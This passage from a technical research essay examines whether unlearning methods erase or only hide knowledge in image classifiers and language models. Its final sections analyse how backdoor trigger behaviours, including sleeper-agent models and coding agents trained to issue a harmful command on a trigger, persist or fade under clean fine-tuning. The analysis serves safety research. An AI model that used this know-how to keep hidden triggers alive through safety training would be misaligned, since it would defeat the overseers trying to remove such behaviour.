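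The further training lasted up to 100 epochs, with a penalty of 0.001 (ten times the original) and a learning rate of 0.00001. Retraining then used the same 49,500 images for ten epochs with no penalty. Siddiqui and colleagues also ran versions that added 10 or 100 of the withdrawn images and tested the network on the rest of the withdrawn images.

Unlike an ordinary relearning test, the version with no withdrawn images gives the network no new information about those images. The baseline stayed at about 50% through the same retraining, so if another network rises well above that, its weights must have kept some information about the withdrawn images.

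### What came back

The table shows accuracy on the withdrawn images and on ordinary test images, before and after the retraining.

| Epochs with L2 penalty | Withdrawn, before | Withdrawn, after | Test, before | Test, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.99% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| 10 | 94.5% | 99.3% | 92.5% | 93.4% |
| 30 | 77.75% | 93.6% | 91.7% | 93.2% |
| 50 | 60% | 82.2% | 90.3% | 93.1% |
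| 100 | 41.75% | 66.1% | 88.2% | 92.8% |

After 10 epochs the network's memory of the images was almost intact, and the small part that seemed lost was only hidden. After 50 epochs it scored only ten points above the baseline, but retraining brought back more than half of what it had lost, so it had forgotten less than its score suggested. After 100 epochs it did worse on these images than a network that had never seen them, but with retraining it still recovered to 66%.

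If we take the baseline as exactly 50%, we can divide the original 50-point lead into three parts:

| Epochs | Still visible | Hidden, but returned | Did not return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| 50 | 20% | 44% | 36% |
| 100 | 0% | 32% | 68% |

The penalty both hid the memory and erased it, but hid it faster. Even after 100 epochs the memory counts as dormant, although about two thirds of the lead was gone. Some of the lost lead might return if the classifier were retrained on the withdrawn images themselves, so the last column is an upper limit on what the penalty erased.

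Part of the recovery probably reflects a general improvement in accuracy rather than memory. The penalty also lowered accuracy on ordinary test images, from 93.8% to 88.2%, and removing it restored most of that loss. The same improvement could easily raise accuracy on the withdrawn images from 42% to the baseline's 50%, though it's harder to see how it could raise it to 66%. Siddiqui and colleagues don't report the stricter baseline that would settle the matter, which is a network that had never seen the images and had gone through the same 100 epochs with the penalty.

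Because the withdrawn images were all airplanes, a network could also score higher on them by labeling more images "airplane", without retaining any information about them. That couldn't explain much of the recovery in another version of the experiment, in which Siddiqui and colleagues compared unlearning methods on 500 atypical images from all ten classes. The baseline's accuracy stayed very low, accuracy again returned to nearly 100% with several methods, and the methods ranked in the same order as before.

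Every figure comes from a single run. The percentages before retraining are all multiples of 0.25, which suggests a test on 400 images, where the sampling error would be about 2.5 points. The 16-point lead over the baseline is much larger than that, but differences of a few points between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

### Training without the penalty

When Siddiqui and colleagues continued training with no penalty, the network didn't forget the withdrawn images. This is the study's most useful control because it shows that training on the remaining images wasn't enough to cause the forgetting. In OLMo 2, by contrast, new text overwrote old documents far faster than decay could have shrunk them. The difference is probably that the classifier had already fitted the 49,500 remaining images, so they produced little gradient and overwrote little, and the penalty caused nearly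 all of the forgetting.

Other methods train the network directly to get the withdrawn images wrong. One gives each image a new random label at every step. Another, SCRUB, pushes the network's outputs on those images away from the original outputs while keeping its other outputs steady. Both methods lowered accuracy on the withdrawn images towards the baseline's 50%, but it returned to nearly 100% after retraining on the remaining images alone. The network had therefore kept almost all of its memory of the withdrawn images.

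Tests based only on outputs can miss this. A membership-inference test uses the loss on an image to predict whether the network was trained on it, and chance accuracy is 50%. Siddiqui and colleagues' version was right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB, 52.2% for the baseline and 54.2% for the L2 penalty. By this measure, forgetting worked slightly better with SCRUB than with the L2 penalty, although almost all of the SCRUB network's memory came back.

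Retraining on images from the original training set also restored more of SCRUB's hidden memory than retraining on new images of the same kind. This suggests that retraining on familiar images moves the weights back towards their old values, which also helps restore memory of the withdrawn images because it depends on the same weights. Stone and Jupp found that in linear networks, relearning some associations improved recall of the others after noise was added to the weights but worsened it after the weights decayed. Relearning helped in both cases in these classifiers, so their result doesn't seem to carry over.

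### Withdrawing a whole class

Results differ when an experimenter removes an entire class, because every remaining example then trains the network to give some other answer. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) reports that after further training on the other CIFAR-10 classes, average accuracy on the removed classes was 48% but varied very widely. A network trained from scratch without those classes scored 0% on them.

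Further training of only the final layer also reduced accuracy on the withdrawn classes to 0%. The earlier layers did not change, so they kept whatever they had learned about those classes. As with the silenced eye genes of cavefish, a change in one place had switched off parts that still worked.

Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, tested whether a network can relearn a withdrawn class without training on any real images. They generated random inputs to the final layer and kept those it classified with least confidence. They labelled these as the withdrawn class, retrained only the final layer on them, and then tested the network on real photographs. For several unlearning methods, this retraining restored recognition of the withdrawn class and left the network's other abilities largely unharmed.

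However, only some of those methods resulted in more recovery than in a matched network that had never seen the class. Good general features can separate a new class from the others with very little help, so fast recovery alone is weak evidence of memory. The atypical airplanes mostly avoid this problem because general features don't raise the baseline above 50%.

### Which penalty it probably was

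Siddiqui and colleagues call their penalty weight decay, which could mean either an L2 penalty or decoupled decay. The arithmetic strongly favours L2 inside Adam. With 49,500 images in batches of 128, an epoch takes 387 steps, and 100 epochs take 38,700. At a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.001, decoupled decay would shrink an idle weight by

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁸)^38,700 ≈ 0.04%.

A change this small couldn't make the network forget anything, and an L2 penalty under plain gradient descent would have no larger effect. Yet the network forgot only when trained with the penalty.

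With Adam, an L2 penalty can shrink an unused weight by up to 0.00001 per step, so a weight of 0.02 could reach zero in 2,000 steps, or about five epochs. Most weights would take longer because they still contribute slightly to classifying the remaining images, which fits the slow decline in the table.

This is an inference, because Siddiqui and colleagues name Adam only for the original training. It is more likely because the weight decay setting for Adam in PyTorch, a widely used library, is an L2 penalty, according to *Difference between Adam and AdamW implementation*, a thread on the library's forum. PyTorch runs AdamW as the same routine with decoupled decay switched on. If the inference is right, repeating the experiment with AdamW and the same settings would produce almost no forgetting.

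### Noise compared with decay

Siddiqui and colleagues also added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight, then trained on the remaining images with no penalty. After one epoch, accuracy on the withdrawn images was 43.5%, and after the usual retraining it was 61.1%. They tried six durations, from 1 to 100 epochs, for the training between the noise and the retraining, and the final accuracy stayed between 58.6% and 61.7%.

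The noise left about a fifth of the original lead, while 100 epochs under the L2 penalty left about a third. The gap between 61% and 66% is small for single runs, though all six noise results fall on the same side of the L2 result. The noise was clearly faster, since one epoch under the L2 penalty had erased nothing. Speed matters because the 100 epochs took about 2.5 hours, and training the network from scratch took only about three.

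Noise of 0.02 is large for this network. A common rule for setting random starting weights gives them a standard deviation of 0.021 in the widest layers of a ResNet-18, which hold most of its weights, so the noise was about as large as the starting weights.

Unlike uniform shrinking, adding random noise to a network's weights destroys information. If we add noise to a network that saw the withdrawn images and to one that didn't, the same final weights could have come from either, and more noise makes it harder to tell which. Later training on other data cannot recover what the noise has hidden. Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues use this idea in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* to design a method with a formal guarantee, based on noisy fine-tuning on the remaining data.

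The noise in the classifier experiment does not provide any such guarantee. A memory spread over millions of weights can survive even if the noise is large enough to hide it in each individual weight, which may be why accuracy returned to 61% instead of stopping at 50%.

Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, apply decay and noise together. At every step, they multiply each weight by a number α, slightly below one, and add (1 − α) times a freshly drawn random starting weight. With α at 0.999, an idle weight would keep 0.7% of its old value after 5,000 steps. They report strong resistance to relearning, but their method also directly raises the loss on the unwanted data, so the result doesn't show how much the decay and noise contribute.

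Tran and Woo measure forgetting by retraining the network on the unwanted data and adding up how far its error is above the final level at each step. Slower relearning gives a higher total. They try to maximize this total, which is questionable because a network that relearns more slowly than a never-trained baseline probably has some other damage.

### Distance from the original weights

Siddiqui and colleagues looked for a property of the weights that would predict whether a memory returns. The best they found was the distance between the network before and after unlearning:

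distance = √(Σ(w_after − w_before)²),

where the sum runs over all the weights. Noise of 0.02 on 11 million weights gives a distance of about 0.02 × √11,000,000, or 66. Methods that act on the network's outputs, such as SCRUB and random labels, moved the weights much less, and their memories came back. The L1 and L2 penalties moved them further and gave more protection.

They then used the prediction to design a method, training on the remaining images while rewarding distance from the original weights. The resulting network resisted relearning about as well as any in the main experiment. This is better evidence than a correlation across existing methods because they changed the distance deliberately.

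A second measure did less well. Siddiqui and colleagues moved the weights in a straight line from the original network to the later one and recorded accuracy along the way. Accuracy collapsed midway for the baseline and for the L1 and L2 penalties. It didn't collapse for SCRUB, so the SCRUB network was still in the same region as the original. But a network trained specifically to produce this collapse ended up fairly close to the original weights and was easier to restore than the networks that had moved far away.

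Distance can't be the whole explanation, however, because halving every weight moves a network by half its overall size but keeps the weights in the same proportions. Siddiqui and colleagues tried this, then trained on the remaining images, so any erasure should come from the later training. They plot the recovery from this method and the L1 results without giving percentages for either. L1 might be expected to erase more than L2, but they group the two together and don't describe either as better.

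Work on language models supports both the finding and the objection. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) compares three ways of removing toxic behaviour, and the one that changed the weights most was the hardest to reverse. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that where the weights change matters as well as how much. Changes should target weights that matter for the unwanted data and avoid those that matter for everything else. This seems right, and it would explain why random noise, which affects all weights alike, damages the model's other abilities so much.

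A badly damaged network can also look as if it has forgotten thoroughly. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), some heavily altered language models recovered little of the unwanted knowledge because their general behaviour had collapsed. The noisy classifiers hadn't collapsed, but they were less accurate on ordinary test images. They scored 84.5% after one epoch and about 90% after retraining, compared with 92.8% for the network trained for 100 epochs with the L2 penalty. Siddiqui and colleagues found that the methods that best resisted relearning had the lowest test accuracy.

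### Other images and a larger network

Siddiqui and colleagues repeated part of the comparison on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs. The table gives accuracy before and after retraining without any withdrawn images.

| Method | Withdrawn, before | Withdrawn, after | Test, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 67.5% | 63.5% | 86.4% |
| SCRUB | 85.7% | 93.4% | 86.5% |
| Noise | 74.0% | 78.9% | 84.7% |
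| Rewarded distance | 84.4% | 73.9% | 84.3% |

Noise worked less well here than on CIFAR-10, leaving the network 15 points above the baseline. Rewarding distance left it about ten points above, after retraining had lowered its accuracy on the withdrawn images instead of raising it. The order of these two methods is uncertain because the percentages before retraining are consistent with a test on only 77 images, in which each image changes the result by 1.3 points. The baseline had seen none of the withdrawn images and still did better on test images than the network did after either method, so forgetting does not have to lower test accuracy as these methods did.

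Results were also weaker on a ResNet-34, which has about 21 million weights. Siddiqui and colleagues kept the settings they had chosen for the smaller network, and the method that rewards distance, which had been their best on CIFAR-10, no longer prevented the memory from returning. They later list this method among the robust ones, probably meaning the noise method. They blame the untuned settings, which is plausible because the larger network's accuracies were also inconsistent with all the earlier results. The L2 penalty still resisted relearning on the larger network without adjustment.

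## Language models that are shrunk and retrained

Lee and colleagues shrank all the weights of a language model at once, rather than gradually as the penalty did in the classifier experiments. They then retrained the model to do everything it had done before except predict Korean text or, in a second set of experiments, multiply and divide. They varied the amount of shrinking to see how it affected the return of the missing ability.

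### Copying a model that never learned Korean

Lee and colleagues trained a bilingual model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, then trained it to copy the outputs of an English-only model. Both models had about 100 million weights. The bilingual model then relearned Korean much faster than the English-only model learned it, and it was faster at all ten learning rates they tried.

The result was the same for arithmetic. A model of about 300 million weights learned all four operations, then learned to copy a baseline that could only add and subtract. Multiplication and division came back quickly when training rewarded them again.

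Weight decay could hardly have affected either result. Copying took about 1,500 steps in the language experiment, and a decay of 0.1 would shrink an idle weight by only about 3% in that time. The arithmetic models were trained without weight decay.

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, studied what remains inside language models with three billion weights after they are made to forget facts about famous people. They estimated how much each neuron raises or lowers the probability of the right answer by multiplying the neuron's activation by the gradient of that probability. Unlearning mostly strengthened the influences that lowered the probability, and did less to weaken those that raised it. Much of the original mechanism therefore remained, with new suppression added, as in the account of how animals lose a learned fear.

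When Yang and colleagues retrained one of these models on a tenth of the forgotten facts, its accuracy on the rest rose from zero to between 18% and 68%, depending on which existing unlearning method they had used. Random guessing would get about a third right, so only the larger recoveries are good evidence that the facts had survived.

### Shrinking the weights and rebuilding the model

Lee and colleagues began their remedy by suppressing the unwanted ability. They trained the bilingual model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens whenever it saw Korean, while preserving its English. After 100 steps, its loss on Korean had risen from 3.47 to 12.38. A model that gave equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary would have a loss of 12.45, so almost no Korean was left in the bilingual model's outputs. Its loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99.

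They then replaced every weight w with

(1 − α)w + αβn,

where n is a fresh random starting weight. Setting α to 0 changes nothing, and setting both α and β to 1 gives a new, untrained network. In the main experiments β was 0.1.

Finally, they retrained the damaged model to copy the outputs of the suppressed model. Retraining stopped when the damaged model reached 95% of the suppressed model's performance on the abilities they wanted to keep, or after one pass through the original training data.

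As α rose from 0.1 to 0.8, the rebuilt models relearned the missing ability more slowly. An α of 0.2 already made a noticeable difference in the language experiment, but the arithmetic experiment needed at least 0.55. At the strongest setting, relearning was about as slow as in a model trained from scratch without the unwanted material, so by this test the ability was close to erased.

This took 60 to 80% of the computation needed to train that model from scratch. At an α of 0.6, retraining used about 35% of the original training data for language and 20% for arithmetic. The actual computation is somewhat higher, because Lee and colleagues count training steps, and each step also requires running the suppressed model to get the outputs to copy. This adds roughly a third to the computation.

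The result also depends on how well the first stage suppresses the ability. In a related experiment, new networks with random weights were trained to copy models that different methods had suppressed. After one method, an arithmetic model still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems, compared with 1.3% after the best method. The network that copied the first model relearned those operations faster than the network that copied the second, perhaps because the first model's outputs still contained some information about them.

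### What shrinking does and what retraining does

The amount of shrinking, set by α, mattered much more than the amount of noise, set by β. Lee and colleagues tried values of β from 0.05 to 1 at several values of α, and changing β usually had little effect on relearning. Noise helped mainly when α was only 0.1.

This seems to conflict with the argument that uniform shrinking destroys no information. Right after the shrinking, anyone who knew α could divide every weight by (1 − α) and recover the old weights plus noise, which is αβ/(1 − α) times the size of a random starting weight. The table gives this factor for β = 0.1.

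| α | Share of each old weight left | Noise after scaling back up, relative to starting weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 0.03 |
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0.40 |

Image classifiers kept about a fifth of their memory under noise about as large as their starting weights. The noise here is much smaller, so most of the information about Korean must have survived until retraining began.

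Shrinking still stops the model from working. Attention scores depend on a product of two weight matrices. With α at 0.6, each matrix is scaled by 0.4, so the scores fall to 0.4², or 16%, of their former size if the inputs stay the same. The model then spreads its attention too evenly.

Lee and colleagues also shrank a larger public model, Gemma 2 2B, without adding noise. At an α of 0.6, its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 55% to 25%, the level of guessing, even after retraining on 300 million tokens. Multiplying every weight by 2.5 before retraining would have returned the score to 55%, apart from rounding errors.

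Retraining rebuilds the English circuits because the model learns to copy outputs that support English. On Korean text, it learns to spread its predictions evenly, so nothing rebuilds the Korean circuits. Their small weights also make them easier for new learning to overwrite. This explanation fits the results, though Lee and colleagues didn't trace the Korean circuits through retraining.

The paper's results don't separate the effect of shrinking from the effect of retraining. Even the runs without noise included retraining, and models with a higher α generally needed more of it. Isolating the effect of shrinking would take at least two comparisons that the paper doesn't include. One is between models that get the same amount of retraining with and without shrinking, and the other requires a model that is shrunk but not retrained.

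The bilingual model that copied the English-only baseline is nearly a test of retraining alone, because it went through a full pass of copying with its weights at full strength. It kept its Korean. Shrinking is reversible, so it can't have removed the information by itself either. Erasing the information in these experiments therefore probably requires both shrinking and retraining.

The missing test would be easy to misread. A model whose weights had only shrunk would relearn Korean slowly at first because none of its circuits worked properly. The tester would have to scale the weights back up first, or check whether the model relearned English just as slowly.

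Ordinary weight decay can shrink an unused weight just as far. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay of 0.1, such a weight falls to 40% of its size, equivalent to an α of 0.6, in about 30,500 steps. But the gradient keeps circuits that are in use at working strength throughout, so the model never has to rebuild them. Less rebuilding should mean less overwriting, so the same amount of shrinkage would probably erase less.

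Shrinking all the weights is also wasteful, because most of the retraining goes into repairing abilities the model was meant to keep. Shrinking only the weights that matter most for the unwanted knowledge, in line with *Distance Is Not Enough*, should require less repair, if those weights can be found.

### Decay and noise at every step

Tran and Woo apply decay and noise throughout unlearning instead of once. Their α is the share of each weight that remains after a step, which is the opposite of Lee's α. They expect that enough steps will turn trained weights into something like new random starting weights.

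The noise should end up much smaller than that. The random weights that successive steps add partly cancel one another. Without any gradient, the noise settles at

√((1 − α)/(1 + α))

times the size of a starting weight, or 2.2% for an α of 0.999. The process is therefore mostly decay. A weight that began at the typical starting size would take about 3,800 steps to shrink to the level of the noise.

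Tran and Woo found that decay and noise slowed relearning in image classifiers, even when the network wasn't directly trained to get the unwanted examples wrong. In an image generator, however, adding decay and noise to two existing unlearning methods made relearning slightly faster. The total error during relearning fell from 538 to 524 with one method and from 530 to 525 with the other.

They suspect that the optimizer caused the difference, because the generator relearned with Adam and the classifiers with plain gradient descent. This is plausible, since Adam can rebuild small weights quickly even when their gradients are small. But the differences are only 1 to 3%, so they may not mean much.

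### Networks with readable rules

Nobody can yet read a language model's weights well enough to tell whether the model has lost its Korean. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (Kodama, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) used two-layer networks whose weights can be read to see what they have learned. Each network took a list of true-or-false inputs and learned to answer yes if they satisfied any of several rules. One rule might require inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 all to be true. After training, neurons that detected a rule had clearly positive weights on that rule's inputs.

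Kodama and colleagues removed rules in three ways:

- Gradient ascent trained the network to get examples of the rule wrong.
- The task-vector method trained the network further on the rule, then subtracted the resulting weight change from the original weights.
- Distillation trained a new network, starting from random weights, to copy the original's answers on the other rules.

They then trained the networks for up to 60 epochs, either on the lost rule or only on the others. A rule counted as recovered when the network recognised 80% of its examples. The table gives results for rules that shared no inputs.

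| Removal method | Median epochs to recover, training on the lost rule | Networks that recovered it, training only on other rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 46% |
| Task vector | 10 | 83% |
| Distillation | 17 | 0% |

The distilled network never learned the lost rule, so it can serve as a rough never-trained baseline. When training included the lost rule, the other networks had only a modest head start, taking 41% and 59% as long as the distilled network. The difference was much clearer when training used other rules. When rules shared some inputs, recovery of the lost rule rose to 83% after gradient ascent and 100% after the task-vector method, but only 6% of distilled networks recovered it.

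The weights help to explain this. Kodama and colleagues compared their directions before and after removal, on a scale where 0 means the same direction and 1 means unrelated directions. Gradient ascent and the task-vector method left the weights below 0.02, while the distilled networks were close to 1. Both of the first two methods had stopped the network from recognising the rule while barely changing the pattern that encoded it. (Uniform shrinking would score exactly 0 on this scale, which ignores size.)

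Kodama and colleagues argue that unrelated training restored the rules by moving the weights back toward their original values, rather than through small, random changes that happened to undo a shallow removal. After removal by the task-vector method, over 90% of the movement in each rule's weights during this training lay along the line between the altered and original weights.

That measurement is weaker evidence than it looks, because it ignores whether the weights moved forwards or backwards along the line. Also, all the inputs to a rule play the same role, so any training may tend to raise or lower their weights together. Two such changes would lie along the same line even if neither reversed the other. The recoveries are stronger evidence that the rules survived than the measurement is of how they returned.

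### Skills that training stops rewarding

In relaxed selection, a trait simply stops being useful. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) describes an experiment that resembles this more closely than any of these removal methods do. Marosi and Antal trained language models of 10 million to 163 million weights to predict moves in chess games, with a weight decay of 0.1. Once a model could respond legally to check, they kept the games the same but stopped counting its predictions in check positions towards the loss. They also removed the skill from other models directly, including by gradient ascent.

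When training rewarded the skill, models that had never been rewarded for it before needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens as models that had once had it, even though both started from the same score. The skill was therefore dormant in the models that had once had it.

Decay had little time to do more. The longest withdrawal lasted 64 million tokens, or about 490 steps at the batch size used for retraining. At the peak learning rate of 0.004, decay would have shrunk an idle weight by only about 18%.

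A model can nearly stop showing a skill once the training signal for it is withdrawn. In models that wrote molecules as strings of characters, withdrawing the signal for closing rings cut the probability of the correct character from about 0.9 to between 0.01 and 0.04. Across all the removal methods, models that had never learned to close rings still needed 4 to 11 times as many tokens to learn the skill as models that had lost it. The advantage of earlier training was smaller for English grammar, where never-trained models needed 0.8 to 2.7 times as many.

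Like the two-layer networks, the chess models recovered the lost skill without practising it. After gradient ascent, 12 steps of training on other positions raised the share of probability on legal escapes, rather than moves that left the king in danger, to between 0.81 and 0.91. The same training changed this share by less than 0.03 in models that had never learned the skill.

Marosi and Antal also show why the baseline needs general training. As chess models improved at everything else, they became much quicker at learning to handle check for the first time. The most advanced models needed less than 1% of the tokens that an untrained network needed, or 3 to 7.5% including the warm-up steps before the signal returned. If researchers had used an untrained network as the baseline for a relearning test, they would have concluded that the skill was dormant in models that had never been taught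 it. Lee and colleagues largely avoided this mistake because their baselines had already learned English or addition and subtraction.

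## Hidden trigger behaviours under further training

Marosi and Antal's chess models kept a skill through a short period in which training stopped rewarding it. A hidden trigger behaviour, which security researchers call a backdoor, is a similar case and closer to a learned disposition. Someone trains a language model to behave normally unless a rare phrase appears in its input, then trains it further on text that never contains the phrase. The behaviour often fades far faster than weight decay could shrink it, and sometimes it hardly fades at all, even though nothing in the new text rewards or corrects it.

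### Why ordinary text leaves a trigger circuit alone

Suppose one neuron outputs 1 when the trigger phrase is present and 0 otherwise, and a weight v connects it to the neurons that produce the behaviour. The gradient for v is the neuron's output multiplied by an error signal from later layers. On text without the phrase, the output and therefore the gradient are 0, but weight decay still shrinks v.

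Real trigger circuits share weights with circuits that ordinary text does use. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, estimate the effect of this sharing. Let B be the loss on the trigger behaviour, which is low when the model shows it reliably. After one step of plain gradient descent on ordinary data,

B_after ≈ B_before − η (g_B · g_ordinary),

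where g_B and g_ordinary are the gradients of the two losses. If the gradients have nothing in common, their product is zero and the behaviour stays as it was. If they point in partly opposite directions, the product is negative and the behaviour weakens. The product was negative in all three models they tested, so ordinary training did work against the behaviour, but only as a side effect.

Without shared weights, further training would remove a trigger very slowly. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) proves that enough clean training removes a trigger if the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction by at least some amount m. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate η then closes at least a fraction of about ηm of the remaining distance. Ordinary data add no curvature in the direction of a circuit they never activate, so the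 only curvature there is the λ added by an L2 penalty. Removal therefore takes on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps, the same as under decay alone. With η = 0.00005 and λ = 0.01, that is 2 million steps. This is consistent with *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024), which reports that fine-tuning on clean data often leaves a model in the region where the trigger still works.

### Overwriting by noise

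The other pressure on an unused circuit is the noise in training steps. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured its effect without triggers. They trained small transformers on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of the grammar's rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules, but their internal representations of those rules stayed intact for orders of magnitude more steps before degrading.

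The two speeds follow from Adam's nearly constant step size of about η. In t steps, a weight moves ηt if the steps all point the same way, but only about η√t if their signs are random. Tripling the learning rate should therefore make steady forgetting three times as fast and noisy forgetting nine times as fast. Luo and colleagues tried three learning rates, and the loss of behaviour followed the steady pattern while the loss of representations followed the noisy one. They also changed the training objective so that it stopped pushing against rules the model had already suppressed. The representations still degraded on the same schedule, which is good evidence that noise was responsible.

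A trigger circuit should mostly skip the fast stage, because ordinary text rarely contradicts it. That leaves noise and weight decay. Over 3,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00005, random full-size steps would move a weight of 0.02 by about 0.0027, roughly ninety times more than the 0.00003 from a weight decay of 0.01. Luo and colleagues found that weight decay hastened the loss of representations only when the decay timescale, 1/(ηλ), was shorter than the time noise needed anyway, and in ordinary fine-tuning it's usually much longer.

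They saw the same two stages in a model trained on English and French and then on English alone. The model almost stopped writing French within 100 steps. Training on French restored the language immediately while the model's representations of French lasted, but much more slowly once they had degraded. Noise can evidently bring a dormant ability closer to being erased. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) likewise attribute the forgetting of recited text to conflict with other training influences.

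### Early evidence that triggers survive

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues made this question prominent with *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They fine-tuned an Anthropic Claude model to show hidden behaviours, such as inserting security flaws into code, and then gave it safety training. The behaviours could survive supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

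In their summary of that work in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) also report that larger models, and models that reasoned in a hidden chain of thought before answering, were more likely to keep the behaviours. They add that supervised fine-tuning was the most effective way to remove the behaviours, especially from smaller models.

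Later results on model size conflict. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a behaviour during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, then put the models through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. At the end, the trigger worked on 13.1% of prompts in a model with 0.6 billion weights, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. In the largest model, the rate hardly changed between stages (92.0%, 91.3%, 92.7%).

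These figures are less alarming than they look, because a prompt counted if the behaviour appeared in at least one of 32 attempts. An average rate of 8% per attempt could produce the 92.7%. The figures also can't show how much the first clean stage eroded the behaviour, because the rate was low after pretraining, when the models hadn't yet learned the chat format, and rose during fine-tuning as they learned it. The larger models may have learned the behaviour better in the first place.

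### Predicted and observed fading

Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, found that 250 documents could plant a behaviour in models of up to 13 billion weights. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so on average about a billion tokens of clean text separated these documents. If each step covered 2 million tokens, weight decay had only about 500 steps to act between one document and the next. With a decay of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0003, an idle weight would shrink by only 1.5% in that time.

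Researchers trained three versions of Pythia 6.9B, an open model, to switch from English to German at a trigger, then continued pretraining without the trigger examples for at least 1,700 steps. All three versions switched almost every time at first, and the behaviour faded slowly at different speeds. One version lost it faster than another early on but showed it more often after 3,000 steps. In a separate run, the switching rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so it fell fastest at the start. Weight decay is a poor explanation for that curve because it removes the same tiny fraction of each weight at every step.

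Fine-tuning removed a different behaviour almost completely. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had learned to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them, and 100,000 clean examples brought this close to zero. (One caption gives 32,000 steps, but 100,000 examples in batches of 32 make about 3,100.)

Zhan and colleagues studied coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands. The agents issued a harmful command when the trigger appeared in all 100 test cases. Fine-tuning on ordinary coding tasks, the usual next step for developers, then sharply reduced how often they did so. The table compares these results with the shrinkage expected in an idle weight from weight decay alone.

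| Model and clean training | Steps | Learning rate | Weight decay | Predicted shrinkage | Trigger works afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B, pretraining (Souly and colleagues) | 1,700 or more | 0.0001 (assumed) | 0.1 (assumed) | 1.7% after 1,700 steps | slow decline from about 100% |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuning (Souly and colleagues) | about 3,100 | 0.00005 | 0.1 (assumed) | 1.6% | near 0% |
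| Qwen 3B, fine-tuning (Zhan and colleagues) | 3,000 | 0.00005 | 0.01 (assumed) | 0.15% | 8% |
| Qwen 7B, same | 3,000 | 0.00005 | 0.01 (assumed) | 0.15% | 20% |
| Qwen 30B, same | 3,000 | 0.00005 | 0.01 (assumed) | 0.15% | 7% |

The weight decay assumed for the Qwen models is the value Zhan and colleagues used when planting the behaviour. A wrong guess would matter little, because an idle weight would halve in 3,000 steps at this learning rate only if the decay were about 4.6, hundreds of times the assumed value. A circuit that multiplies several weights would fade a few times faster than a single weight, but still far too slowly to halve in that time.

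Runs with the same predicted shrinkage also ended very differently. Zhan and colleagues trained the 7-billion-weight model for 3,100 more steps on the same coding tasks, and the rate fell only from 20% to 17%. Starting near the end of that run, they then trained it for another 3,100 steps on tasks it hadn't seen, and the rate fell to 2%. A branch that stayed on the old tasks was still at 16% after 800 steps. The model had already been through the old tasks several times, so more training on them probably overwrote little, as in Siddiqui and colleagues' classifiers. Unlike the old tasks, the new ones came from failed attempts, so novelty may not be the whole explanation. Decay can't explain the difference, because the learning rate was the same and the two long runs had the same number of steps.

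Reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning left the behaviour almost unchanged. The rate fell from 8% to 7% in one model, stayed at 20% in another, and rose from 7% to 8% in the third. This is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is bad at removing triggers, because this stage had no weight decay and only 150 steps, at a peak learning rate of 0.0000005. Its learning rates sum to at most 0.000075, compared with 0.15 for the fine-tuning, so Adam could move the weights about 2,000 times less. Almost any learned behaviour should survive such a small change.

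Some triggers fade even sooner. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) reports that clean fine-tuning reduced a simple trigger's success rate to 0% in a model with 1.5 billion weights and to below 5% in a model with 1 billion.

Training data that directly oppose the behaviour suppress it much faster than ordinary data. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), 20 large training steps on data aimed at a particular trigger were enough to suppress it. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German when given a trigger, then fine-tuned it on German questions with English answers. A hundred of these examples cut the rate of the triggered behaviour to below 30%. Such fast suppression may well leave the circuit dormant, as it did in the networks of Kodama and colleagues.

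### An experiment that changes only weight decay

One small experiment varies weight decay by itself. In *Thinking Wrong in Silence*, Parekh (2026) trained a model with 124 million weights on 9,000 clean examples for 25 epochs, using three learning rates and three strengths of weight decay. The table shows how often the trigger still worked.

| Learning rate | No decay | Decay 0.01 | Decay 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
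| 0.00001 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 0.00003 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 0.0001 | 33% | 69% | 0% |

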